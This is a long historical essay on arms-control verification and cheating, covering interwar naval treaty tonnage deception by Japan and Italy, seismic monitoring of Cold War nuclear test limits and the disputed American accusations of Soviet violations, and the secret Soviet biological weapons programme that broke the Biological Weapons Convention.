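The treaty caused a political crisis in Tokyo. Prime Minister Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to get it approved, and he won the navy's acceptance by agreeing to a larger building programme. Six weeks after final approval, a nationalist shot him, and he later died. Kato Kanji's fleet faction then gradually drove supporters of the treaties out of influential posts.

### Cruisers heavier than their declared weight

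Japan and Italy both built cruisers that exceeded their declared weight. The actual figures below are approximate because a ship's weight changed during construction and with each refit.

| Class | Ships | Declared tons | Actual standard tons when built | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Myoko* (Japan) | 4 | 10,000 | about 11,000 | 10% |
| *Mogami* (Japan) | 4 | 8,500 | about 11,000 | 29% |
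| *Zara* (Italy) | 4 | 10,000 | about 11,500 | 15% |

Hall reports a larger excess, about 3,000 tons, for the *Myoko* class (which he calls the *Nachi* class) and the *Atago* class that followed. His figure may include weight added in later refits, or some of the ships' fuel.

A ship can exceed its planned weight without anyone intending to cheat. Naval architects had to estimate the weight of thousands of parts that did not yet exist, and naval staffs could add weapons late in the design. The *Myoko* class appears to have started as an honest attempt to meet the 10,000-ton limit and then grown. Architects could also overestimate weight. The first American treaty cruisers came out about 900 tons under the limit, so their designers had sacrificed armour unnecessarily.

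Japanese designers ran into trouble by fitting too much on small hulls. In March 1934 one of the new torpedo boats, *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm and most of her crew died. Investigators found she was top-heavy. In September 1935 a typhoon damaged many ships of a Japanese fleet on exercise, and the navy discovered that some of its hulls were too weak. It had to strengthen ships and widen them with bulges, which made them heavier.

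The *Mogami* class exceeded its declared tonnage through both this kind of growth and a deliberate lie. Japan declared the ships at 8,500 tons but designed them for about 9,500. Growth and repairs added about another 1,500 tons a ship. Italy's navy wanted the *Zara* class to have eight 8-inch guns and armour up to 150 mm thick, and went ahead although it could not fit both within 10,000 tons.

Whatever the cause of the discrepancy, a government had a duty to report the true figure once it knew it. The London Treaty required each of the three main powers to declare a cruiser's standard displacement again when the ship was finished, so a navy that had made an honest mistake could have corrected the number then. Japan kept to the old figures, which turned an accidental error into deception.

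For the four *Mogami* ships, the hidden tonnage was

4 × (11,000 − 8,500) = 10,000 tons,

which is a tenth of Japan's whole light-cruiser allowance of 100,450. The ships took up 34,000 tons of the allowance on paper. At their real weight, that would have paid for only three of them, so the false figure gained Japan roughly one large cruiser. Japan finished the last two in 1937, after the treaty had expired, but the treaty also limited the tonnage that a navy could start to build.

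The class was also designed so that heavier turrets could be fitted later. Each ship carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five triple turrets, which made it a light cruiser under the treaty. In 1939 and 1940 Japan replaced these with ten 8-inch guns. It already had the twelve heavy cruisers that the London Treaty allowed, and the conversion gave it four more within about a year. The new guns were legal by then because no treaty limited Japan any longer, but Japan had prepared this breakout while the limit was in force.

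### What the other navies knew

After the Washington conference, analysts at the US Office of Naval Intelligence assumed that every signatory would try to evade the treaty and deceive the others, but they had few means of proving it. Munson reports that the office often could not determine the exact tonnage of Japanese ships because Japan's navy ministry made deceptive statements, and could not tell how large the deception was.

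American attachés in Tokyo relied on newspapers, naval journals, and talkative, sometimes drunk, acquaintances. About 95 per cent of the information naval intelligence gathered there came from published Japanese sources. These were unlikely to give a ship's true weight, and the Japanese government tightly restricted where foreign intelligence officers could go.

Codebreakers did much better, but they uncovered negotiating positions rather than the weights of ships. In 1929 Henry Stimson, then secretary of state, stopped the American work on foreign codes, but the British continued theirs. According to Webster, in *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930*, the British deciphered 397 messages between the delegations in London and their governments, and had almost completely broken the Japanese codes. One message showed that Japan's delegates thought they had won all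 they could and wanted permission to settle, which was valuable in a negotiation about ratios.

The clearest physical evidence came by accident in 1936, when an explosion aboard the Italian *Zara*-class cruiser *Gorizia* forced her into a British dry dock at Gibraltar. The dockyard could measure her hull there, and the British learned that she was well over 10,000 tons but made no public issue of it.

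Governments had several reasons not to accuse each other publicly. They rarely had proof they could publish, and the treaty gave them nowhere to take a complaint. Britain and the United States had also read the rules generously for their own ships, and would have had to defend those readings in a public dispute. Above all, an accusation might have ended a treaty they still wanted. Hall notes that Britain declined to use the escalator clause when the French and Italian fleets grew, for fear of upsetting its agreement with Japan and the United States. Disputing a thousand tons on a cruiser would have carried the same risk for a smaller gain.

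Britain and the United States also had a simpler way to respond to Japan's extra tonnage. For most of the period they had fewer cruisers and destroyers than the London Treaty allowed, so they could have built more.

### Japan leaves

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington Treaty. The treaty required two years' notice, so its limits lasted until 31 December 1936, when the London limits also expired. At a second conference in London, Japan demanded a "common upper limit", meaning the same maximum for all three navies. Britain and the United States refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936. Britain, France and the United States then signed a treaty that limited the size of ships but not each navy's total tonnage. Hall describes it as offering only "rules of gentlemanly conduct" for a naval race.

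Japan's withdrawal was lawful, and the notice period gave the other signatories two years to respond, but Japan used those years too. Its building programmes of 1931 and 1934 included many ships that the navy planned to finish in 1937, just after the limits ended. The London Treaty had also let Japan keep the battleship *Hiei* as a training ship, provided it removed some of the ship's armour and guns, and enough boilers to limit her speed to 18 knots. By 1940, Japan had rebuilt her as a fully armed battleship.

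Japanese designers had begun work on a much larger battleship in 1934, while the treaties still applied. The navy laid down the first of the class, *Yamato*, in November 1937. She displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, against the old limits of 35,000 tons and 16 inches. The limits no longer bound Japan when construction began, but it kept her size secret so that the Americans would not build a ship to match. She had little effect on the war, and American aircraft sank her in April 1945.

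### Did the treaties do any good?

The case for the treaties rests mainly on battleships. The navies scrapped the ships they had promised to scrap, and the three largest kept to the 35,000-ton limit for as long as it bound them. Italy did not. In October 1934 it began *Littorio*, which it declared at 35,000 tons but which was more than 5,000 tons heavier. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history, present-day historians generally agree that the treaties reduced defence spending and improved relations between the powers. The savings were worthwhile because aircraft and submarines were about to make battleships far less useful.

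The treaties' record on smaller ships is weaker. Hall concludes that after the first cuts in battleships the treaties hardly limited Japan's strength, because Japan built up to its totals and evaded them where it could. But the cheating was small compared with what the Americans chose not to build. Munson cites an estimate that the real ratio between the British, American and Japanese navies between the wars was closer to 5:4:3 than to 5:5:3. On that estimate, Congress left about a fifth of the permitted American fleet unbuilt. By comparison, Japan understated the weights of the *Mogami* class and so gained extra tonnage equal to a tenth of its allowance in one class of ship.

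This counts against the most common criticism of the treaties, that they lulled the democracies into neglecting their defences. Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote a widely read history of the US Navy in the Second World War, thought the navy would have been better prepared if the United States had never signed a naval limitation treaty. Stimson, who had led the American delegation in 1930 and was secretary of war from 1940, rejected this in his memoirs. He blamed Congress and the president, who had public support, for failing to build the ships. Arms Control Wonk points out that in 1936 the United States did not plan to reach even the permitted strength until 1942.

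Stimson was right that the treaty did not forbid those ships, but it made them harder to pay for. Congress hesitated to fund ships that the next conference might abolish, and Hall describes the British Treasury citing each approaching conference to argue against new construction. Britain also cut its cruiser programme in 1927 and 1929, hoping others would follow. Costlow adds that slow rearmament gave Japan a reason to strike early. A Japanese government paper of September 1941 warned that American naval power would overtake Japan's after the following autumn.

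Morison's complaint about Guam and the Philippines is stronger in one respect, because the treaty did forbid the United States to fortify them. That prohibition ended with the treaty in 1936, but in 1939 the House of Representatives voted down money to improve the harbour at Guam, which suggests that the bases would have been weak even without the treaty.

Costlow makes a different objection, that the Washington Treaty only ratified decisions governments had already made. Since 1919 Britain had planned its forces assuming it would fight no great war for ten years. Congress wanted to cut spending. Kato Tomosaburo said that Japan had no chance of completing its planned fleet and that he wanted to scrap it when he could.

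All of this shows that the governments wanted to stop, but not that they would have stopped without an agreement, because each also wanted to be sure that the others would. Britain and the United States were just as reluctant to spend on their navies in 1927, yet after the Geneva talks failed they drifted towards a cruiser race that neither needed. The London Treaty prevented that race, and for the next four years both kept their cruiser, destroyer and submarine fleets at almost exactly their earlier size.

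## Nuclear test limits and the problem of measuring explosions, 1958 to 1990

After the naval treaties expired, the next important limits that rival great powers accepted on their own weapons were on nuclear tests. These limits are fairly easy to monitor from abroad. An open-air explosion spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect, and an underground one shakes the earth thousands of kilometres away.

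For thirty years the United States and the Soviet Union argued mainly about underground explosions. Seismometers could detect them, but could not always tell them from earthquakes or measure their size accurately. In the 1980s the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding a treaty limit on the size of its tests. The accusation was probably false, and came largely from adjusting incorrectly for geology.

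### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on a test ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958 and stopped testing at about the same time, although the Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. They signed no treaty and allowed no inspections, and each refrained from testing while the others did. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to test again but would give notice first. None of the three tested for another twenty months.

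At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government said it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so on 1 September. It set off more than fifty explosions in about two months, nearly all in the atmosphere. The explosion on 30 October had a yield of about 50 megatons (equal to 50 million tons of TNT) and remains the largest in history. No country could organise such a series in a few days. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the largest bomb, recalled in his memoirs that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the weapons scientists in July that tests would resume that autumn. The United States carried out an underground test within two weeks but did not begin a series in the atmosphere until April 1962.

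The Soviet return to testing was a breakout. The Soviet Union prepared its tests while still observing the moratorium, and gained a lead of several months in atmospheric testing. It breached no treaty, because none existed. Inspectors at the Soviet test sites might have noticed the final preparations, but they would have had no reason to object to scientists designing bombs in a laboratory.

President Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again accept a moratorium without inspection. When the Senate considered a test treaty in 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff said they would support it only if the country kept its weapons laboratories strong and stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests quickly.

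### Three inspections or seven

A treaty banning all tests would have had to cover underground ones. In principle, explosions and earthquakes produce different seismic waves, because an explosion pushes rock outwards equally in every direction, while an earthquake happens when two blocks of rock slip past each other. But in the early 1960s seismologists could not reliably see the difference in weak signals from distant stations, and small earthquakes are very common.

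The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious events. In early 1963, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. The numbers reflected how much doubt each government would tolerate, and neither came from a seismologist. Moscow also had a reason to want fewer visits because inspectors could spy. If 100 earthquakes a year looked like possible explosions, inspectors who chose among them at random would visit 7 per cent under the American proposal and 3 per cent under the Soviet one, and would probably miss a single hidden test in either case. The inspections might still have deterred cheating, since intelligence could have guided the choice of sites.

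Daley notes that the two sides disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, as well as the number of inspections. A compromise on five inspections might therefore not have produced a full ban, although people often describe the gap of four inspections as the only obstacle.

### Hiding an explosion in a cavity

A state might also deliberately weaken the seismic signal by decoupling, which means setting off the nuclear device in a large underground cavity. In an ordinary underground test, the device fits tightly in its hole. The blast pushes the surrounding rock beyond its elastic limit, the point past which it does not spring back, so the rock flows outwards and leaves a much bigger hole. The strength of the low-frequency seismic waves is roughly proportional to this added volume. If the device hangs in the middle of a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls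 stays below the elastic limit, the rock springs back and most of the signal disappears.

Physicists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, put forward the idea in 1959, while the Geneva talks were going on. Early calculations suggested that decoupling could make the signal 200 times weaker or more. In the same year American scientists tried it with chemical explosives in salt and first estimated a factor of 100 to 150. No one tested it with a nuclear device until 1966, three years after the negotiations on a full ban had failed. In that experiment, Sterling, the United States set off 0.38 kilotons in a salt cavity left by an earlier explosion of 5.3 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

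The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, puts the true factor at about 70 for slow vibrations. For a 1-kiloton explosion, the factor falls to about 7 at 20 vibrations a second, so stations close enough to record fast vibrations could defeat much of the concealment.

Decoupling also takes a very large hole. In salt, the cavity needs a radius of at least

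25 × Y^(1/3) metres,

where Y is the yield in kilotons. That comes to 43 metres for 5 kilotons and 54 metres for 10. Engineers could dissolve such a cavity out of a salt deposit with water, but for 5 kilotons this would take many months and leave an enormous quantity of brine to dispose of. They could also blast the cavity with another nuclear explosion, but that one would need about 14 times the yield of the test they wanted to hide. A hole that is too small makes matters worse. A 1-kiloton explosion in a cavity 2 metres in radius gives a stronger signal than one packed tightly into rock, because less of the energy goes into melting the rock.

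The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that nobody could credibly use decoupling to hide a test above 10 kilotons. If nobody tried to conceal them, seismologists could identify explosions of less than 1 kiloton. Allowing for decoupling, most experts thought that monitoring a limit of about 5 kilotons would require stations inside the Soviet Union and strict rules on large mining explosions. They did not agree on how to monitor a limit below 1 or 2 kilotons. Decoupling still causes disputes. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* lists a US accusation, made in February 2026, that China had used it in 2020.

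Decoupling therefore gave opponents of a full ban an argument that supporters could not answer with better seismometers alone. In 1963, nobody had yet measured in a nuclear test how much decoupling weakened the seismic signal.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom banned only the tests they could detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which they signed on 5 August 1963, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris crosses the borders of the country that sets them off. The treaty has no inspectors and relies on national technical means, which are each country's own monitoring systems, such as satellites and seismometers.

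More than 100 other countries signed the treaty. France and China did not, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The three original parties never returned to atmospheric testing. The main suspected breach of the ban came in September 1979, when an American satellite recorded a double flash, characteristic of a nuclear explosion, over the southern ocean. Suspicion fell on South Africa and Israel, both parties to the treaty. A White House panel of scientists thought the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion, but many intelligence analysts disagreed, and no government acted.

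The two countries complied less well with the rule about debris. On 18 December 1970 an American underground test called Baneberry broke through the surface in Nevada, and the wind carried radioactive material over neighbouring states. Soviet tests leaked too, and the Reagan administration later declared that some leaks had crossed Soviet borders and violated the treaty. The leaks were accidents and gave neither government a military advantage. Each complained about the other's leaks but did not press the matter far.

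Soviet citizens eventually did more than foreign governments to end nuclear testing in Kazakhstan. In February 1989, two tests there released radioactive gas, which drifted over a town about 45 miles from the test site. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how this set off a protest movement. The last test at the site took place that October, and Kazakhstan closed it in August 1991.

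The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. Roughly two-thirds of all American tests came after 1963, and both superpowers continued to produce new types of warhead. Underground testing was a good substitute for the tests they had given up, which probably helps explain why they complied so well.

### The 150-kiloton limit

At their Moscow summit on 3 July 1974, President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Nixon was a month from resigning and wanted a success at the summit, and they settled on the test limit because they could not agree on long-range missiles.

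The limit had risen during the negotiations. Iklé, by then head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviet side replied, his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, learned overnight that the Defense Department would not accept less than 150, so he raised the offer. Seismologists could have monitored any of these limits from abroad. Van der Vink and Paine think the Americans chose 150 because it interfered least with their weapons programme. It also removed a Soviet advantage, because the largest tests in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union could set off explosions of up to about 3 megatons on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya.

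The limit did not take effect until the spring of 1976, so the two governments had nearly two years to test without it. The United States used the time to test warheads with yields two to seven times the limit. The director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory later testified that these tests had supplied enough data to certify the warheads for two new missiles and a new bomb. He assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same. This testing was legal, as was the rush by navies to build cruisers after 1922.

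A second treaty, signed in May 1976, closed a loophole by applying the same limit to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as those meant for digging canals. An understanding between the two governments, which diplomats called the "whoops" clause, also allowed for one or two slight, accidental excesses a year, because designers cannot predict a yield exactly.

The US Senate did not approve either treaty for another fourteen years, although both countries said they were observing them. The 1974 terms required the two countries to exchange data about their test sites after ratification, including the yields of two past explosions at each site. Foreign seismologists needed this data to measure tests accurately. The Senate held back partly because some members doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately, so the data that would have helped to resolve that doubt stayed secret until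 1988.

### From magnitude to yield

To estimate a yield from abroad, seismologists begin with the P wave, the first wave to arrive, which travels through the earth much as sound travels through air. They measure how far it moves the ground and turn the result into a magnitude:

m = log10(A / T) + C

Here A is the size of the movement in nanometres, T is the time in seconds that one vibration takes, and C corrects for distance. Because the scale is logarithmic, one extra unit of magnitude means a wave ten times as large. They then average the results from many stations and convert the magnitude to a yield with a second formula:

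m = a + b × log10(Y)

Y is again the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants derived from past explosions of known yield. In the 1970s, nearly all the yields known to American analysts came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

Estimating yield is difficult because the value of a depends on the rock. Western North America is geologically young, and the hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the wave well, so an explosion there produces a larger signal than an equal one in Nevada. American scientists had known about such differences since the 1960s. In 1965 they set off an 80-kiloton explosion called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

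The constants that the American government used are secret. Evernden and Marsh (1987) point out, however, that it had published the yields of enough explosions for outsiders to work out an accurate formula for Nevada. In work published in 1981 and 1996, the seismologist John Murphy gave a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for Nevada, and a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for Semipalatinsk. Suppose that stations around the world record an explosion of magnitude 6.0. In Nevada,

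log10(Y) = (6.0 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.57, so Y is about 370 kilotons.

At Semipalatinsk,

log10(Y) = (6.0 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.07, so Y is about 117 kilotons.

The same signal would mean a gross breach of the 150-kiloton limit in Nevada and comfortable compliance in Kazakhstan.

### The American accusations

Soon after the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began to report Soviet tests well over 150 kilotons. The Carter administration complained privately, and Moscow rejected the complaints. In 1977 the centre's scientific advisers agreed unanimously that its formula needed a correction for Soviet geology. But they recommended only about half the correction that the seismic evidence supported, to make sure they did not underestimate a Soviet test.

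According to Murphy's constants, an explosion near the limit produces a magnitude about 0.4 higher at Semipalatinsk than one of the same yield in Nevada. An analyst who subtracts only 0.2 from a Semipalatinsk magnitude of 6.0 and then applies the Nevada formula estimates about 210 kilotons, when the actual yield is 117. The advisers' caution was defensible because it reduced the risk of missing a violation, but it made false accusations much more likely. From 1981 to 1990 the executive branch treated the resulting figures as evidence of "likely" Soviet violations.

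Officials also drew misleading conclusions from the random error that remains in any measurement. They told Congress that seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of estimates for explosions of exactly 150 kilotons would fall between 75 and 300. A Defense Department witness warned that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300, and the department argued that violations of that size could matter militarily. But a 300-kiloton explosion would be measured at 150 or less only about once in 40 times, and at 600 or more just as often.

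A state that cheats cannot control whether measurement error makes a test look larger or smaller. On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test has about a one in five chance of appearing to be within the limit, and three such tests have less than a one in 100 chance of all appearing to be within it. But a single reading above 150 kilotons proves little, because half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will give one. Only the pattern across many tests can show whether a state is cheating.

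Several groups of scientists examined that pattern and found that the Soviet Union had complied with the limit. According to *nuclear test detection*, an article from the University of Alaska's Geophysical Institute, Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University calculated that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons, while those who alleged cheating claimed yields of 260 to 800 kilotons. In *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*, Sykes (1987) also argued that the limit had held back Soviet warhead development.

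The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests might appear to exceed the limit, depending on the method used to estimate yield. About as many American tests appeared to exceed it when analysts applied the same method to them. The office also published yield estimates by Sykes and colleagues for the six largest tests at Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986, which ranged from 140 to 161 kilotons and averaged 150.

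These sources are not fully independent. Sykes sat on the advisory panel for the congressional study, which van der Vink directed. But Lawrence Livermore, which designed nuclear weapons and had much to lose from a full test ban, also studied the Soviet tests statistically and concluded that they were consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

The accusers' other argument was that the largest tests at Semipalatinsk became noticeably bigger about two years after the limit took effect. If the Soviet Union had been testing right up to 150 kilotons until then, it must have been exceeding the limit afterwards. But it may have been testing well below the limit at first, or have moved its larger tests to Semipalatinsk from Novaya Zemlya.

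Van der Vink and Paine believe that the accusations were mainly a way to resist a complete test ban, and that the agencies that judged whether a ban was verifiable did not want one. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that campaigned for a ban, so his view of his opponents' motives calls for some caution. But Frank Gaffney, who was on the other side of the debate and had just left a senior Defense Department post, gave it some support in 1988. He wrote that some officials welcomed long discussions of unsuitable monitoring methods because these delayed a full ban. The Soviet government made such delays easier by publishing almost no yields for its own tests.

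### Measuring each other's tests

There were two ways to get better measurements. One was to improve the seismic method, by placing stations inside the Soviet Union and combining P waves with other kinds of wave. If two methods each have an uncertainty of a factor of two, and their errors are independent, the combined uncertainty falls to a factor of

2^(1/√2), or about 1.6,

and with three methods to about 1.5. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) combined three measures in this way for 96 explosions at a Soviet test site. Averaging does nothing about an error that all the methods share, such as a wrong allowance for geology. To remove that, scientists have to calibrate the site by recording explosions there whose yields they know.

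In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk site, access that the American government had not obtained. The following year the White House rejected a proposal in Congress for twelve official stations, while its witnesses complained that seismologists had no data from Soviet territory.

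The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a hole about ten metres from the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable as it expands, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. Officials claimed accuracy within a factor of 1.3, but the Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismometers could match this at a calibrated site. Near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance to the device changed the CORRTEX estimate by about 50 kilotons. The method also could not help detect secret tests, because it worked only at tests the host had announced.

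In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try the methods at each other's sites. In this Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists watched an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans watched a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans. According to the *Washington Post*, CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit of 150. The State Department said the test had complied, and the Soviet news agency reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140, within the limit. Van der Vink and Paine note that the CORRTEX reading was within the method's stated error even if the true yield was well under 150. The American government was asking others to accept this explanation after refusing for years to accept it from the Soviet Union.

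The US government declined to release the data from the Soviet test, but the press reported a yield of around 120 kilotons. The test's magnitude was about 6.0, for which the uncorrected Nevada formula would have given a yield more than double the limit. In 1989 Soviet scientists also published the yields of many past tests. A seismic station in Norway had recorded a suitable wave from four of them, and all four measurements agreed with the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. Four tests is a small sample, and the yields were Soviet claims, but they fitted what Western seismologists had been saying.

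The Bush administration softened the accusation without formally retracting it. In its February 1990 report on Soviet compliance, it no longer called violations "likely" and said only that past evidence had suggested some. The two governments agreed on new rules that allowed on-site measurement and seismic stations in each other's territory. The Senate unanimously approved the 1974 and 1976 treaties on 25 September 1990, and they entered into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet explosion under the new rules.

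## The ban on biological weapons and the Soviet programme that broke it, 1972 to today

In the 1980s the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale, but Western governments had only weak evidence of this until a senior scientist defected in 1989. During the same decade, the American government accused the Soviet Union of breaking a nuclear test limit that the Soviets were probably observing.

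The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. It bans weapons that spread disease and weapons that use toxins, the poisons that living things produce. It was the first treaty among many states to outlaw a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, but it gave nobody the right to carry out inspections.

### What the convention forbids

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited germ warfare, but states could still make and store biological weapons. In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty to ban the weapons themselves. That November President Nixon unilaterally renounced them for the United States, and by mid-1971 the country had destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union at first wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons, then accepted a separate biological one. According to Suresh's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention*, the Soviets never intended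 to comply.

Article I bans states from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring germs or toxins of a type or in a quantity that they cannot justify for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans them from having weapons or equipment designed to deliver such germs or toxins for hostile purposes. The treaty does not list forbidden germs or set a permitted quantity.

The drafters had good reasons to define the offence by its purpose. The germs that cause anthrax and plague exist in nature, and laboratories need samples of them to diagnose patients and develop vaccines. Banning the germs themselves would have outlawed this work. A list of banned germs would also have gone out of date as biologists discovered or created new ones, whereas a ban on hostile purposes covers any germ.

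This left the treaty without a counting rule. Whether a fermentation tank is legal depends on whether its owner means to make vaccine or a weapon. Quantity offers some guidance, since a country needs only so much vaccine, but a state can always say it is preparing for an epidemic or an enemy attack.

### Complaints to the Security Council

The British draft had also banned research aimed at making weapons and provided for some investigation of complaints. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text. As Suresh explains, Soviet officials feared that inspectors would be American spies. American officials doubted that inspectors would find a hidden Soviet programme, and did not want restrictions on their defensive research. The United States also had little to lose from an unverified ban, because it had already decided to give up the weapons.

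A government that suspects a violation can ask the other parties to consult or complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union was a permanent member of the Council and could veto an investigation of itself, as could the United States and Britain. The complaining state is supposed to supply evidence, and its best evidence may come from spies or intercepted messages that it wants to keep secret. No government made a formal complaint to the Council under the convention until 2022.

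The treaty took effect on 26 March 1975 and had 189 parties by May 2025, according to *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lele, 2025). When the Soviet Union joined, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet armed forces had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and they greatly expanded the programme while diplomats were finishing the treaty. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical company.

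Sources disagree on when Biopreparat was founded. *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), by David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the later Western visits, gives 1973, while *Biopreparat* (2022), by Chas Bartolome, gives 1971. The order that set it up under the civilian administration for the microbiological industry dates from April 1974. The dates probably mark different stages of one secret decision.

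Biopreparat had four or five main institutes and about 40 other sites, including factories that could switch to making weapons in wartime. The whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. A small department of the General Staff, the 15th Directorate, ran its military side, with institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Biopreparat supplied the military with research, new methods and reserve factories. The agriculture ministry had its own programme of weapons against crops and farm animals. The Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised all Soviet weapons development, oversaw the work. In Kelly's account, Biopreparat was at the edge of this system and gave the military programme expertise and a respectable appearance.

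Each institute had two cover stories, which officials called "legends". The first, for local people and most outsiders, was that the institute did civilian research, and about 15 per cent of its work was civilian to make this believable. The second, for staff with a higher clearance, was that it was developing defences against germ warfare. Only those with the highest clearance officially knew that it was developing weapons. At the virus institute in Koltsovo, this was about 30 people out of 4,200. Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the programme, later scoffed at the idea that the others could not guess.

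The KGB, the Soviet security service, had two departments in every institute to guard documents and watch the staff. Officials wrote "special problems" in their papers to mean biological weapons, and institutes used post-office box numbers as addresses. *Pravda* reported in 1975 that the convention had entered into force, but did not print the treaty's articles on what it banned. Scientists in the military institutes knew about the treaty, but many at Biopreparat later said nobody had told them.

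### Why the Soviet leaders did it

In 1971 a group of prominent biologists, including Yuri Ovchinnikov, told the Communist Party's Central Committee in a letter that molecular biology could produce weapons that older methods could not. They also wanted money for their field, in which the Soviet Union was far behind, and military research was a good way to get it. The armed forces were unenthusiastic at first, but the United States had just closed its programme, which gave the Soviet Union a chance to gain an advantage that nobody would match.

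Many people in the programme believed that the United States was cheating too. KGB officers told scientists so in briefings, without offering evidence. The American government had encouraged this belief. In the late 1960s it used double agents to mislead Soviet intelligence about its biological weapons, and after Nixon's renunciation the agents falsely reported that the United States still had a secret programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who published a history of the Soviet programme in 2012, call this "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

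It is less clear that the deception changed a Soviet decision. None of the available papers from the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, mentions it, and the biologists' 1971 proposal did not rely on it. The belief that America was cheating may have done more to reassure the scientists than to motivate their leaders.

Nobody has established what the weapons were for. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not determine whether the Soviet armed forces meant to use them against the United States, China or Europe, or in what circumstances. The military stockpiled only weapons from the older part of the programme, although scientists had tested some newer ones by about 1990. The violation was large, but it may have added very little to Soviet military power.

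### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

What Western governments knew, or suspected, usually differed from what Moscow was saying in public.

| Date | Western evidence | Moscow's public position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | Scarce intelligence, much of it doubtful | It has no biological weapons |
| 1980 | Reports of anthrax near a military site | Tainted meat caused the outbreak |
| 1984 | Enough intelligence for Washington to allege an offensive programme openly | Its research is only defensive |
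| 1990 | A defector's account, which they kept secret | Its research is only defensive |
| 1992 | Visits to four institutes and accounts from several defectors | It violated the convention until 1992 |

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet émigrés reported the deaths in the Western press, and in March 1980 the American government asked for an explanation. Soviet officials replied that the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military biological site in the city.

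The meat story was reasonable enough, because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people can catch it from infected meat. Soviet medical officials presented the story to diplomats in Geneva and to scientists in the United States between 1986 and 1988. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade the US government to renounce biological weapons, found it plausible.

Meselson later led the team that disproved the tainted meat explanation. Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk had kept notes and tissue samples from the autopsies, although the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. The damage was mainly in the victims' chests, so they had breathed in the germs. In 1992 and 1993 the team interviewed survivors and relatives and mapped where each victim had been in the daytime at the start of April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip, about four kilometres long, that ran south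 from the military site. Farm animals had died in villages further along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind blew in that direction on 2 April. Tainted meat would have made people ill wherever they bought and ate it, not mainly downwind of the site. *Science* published the study in 1994.

Even this evidence would not have proved a violation by itself. It showed that anthrax had escaped into the air from a military site, but the convention allows defensive research, and a defensive laboratory can have an accident. A foreign government would still have needed to know how much anthrax the site held and why.

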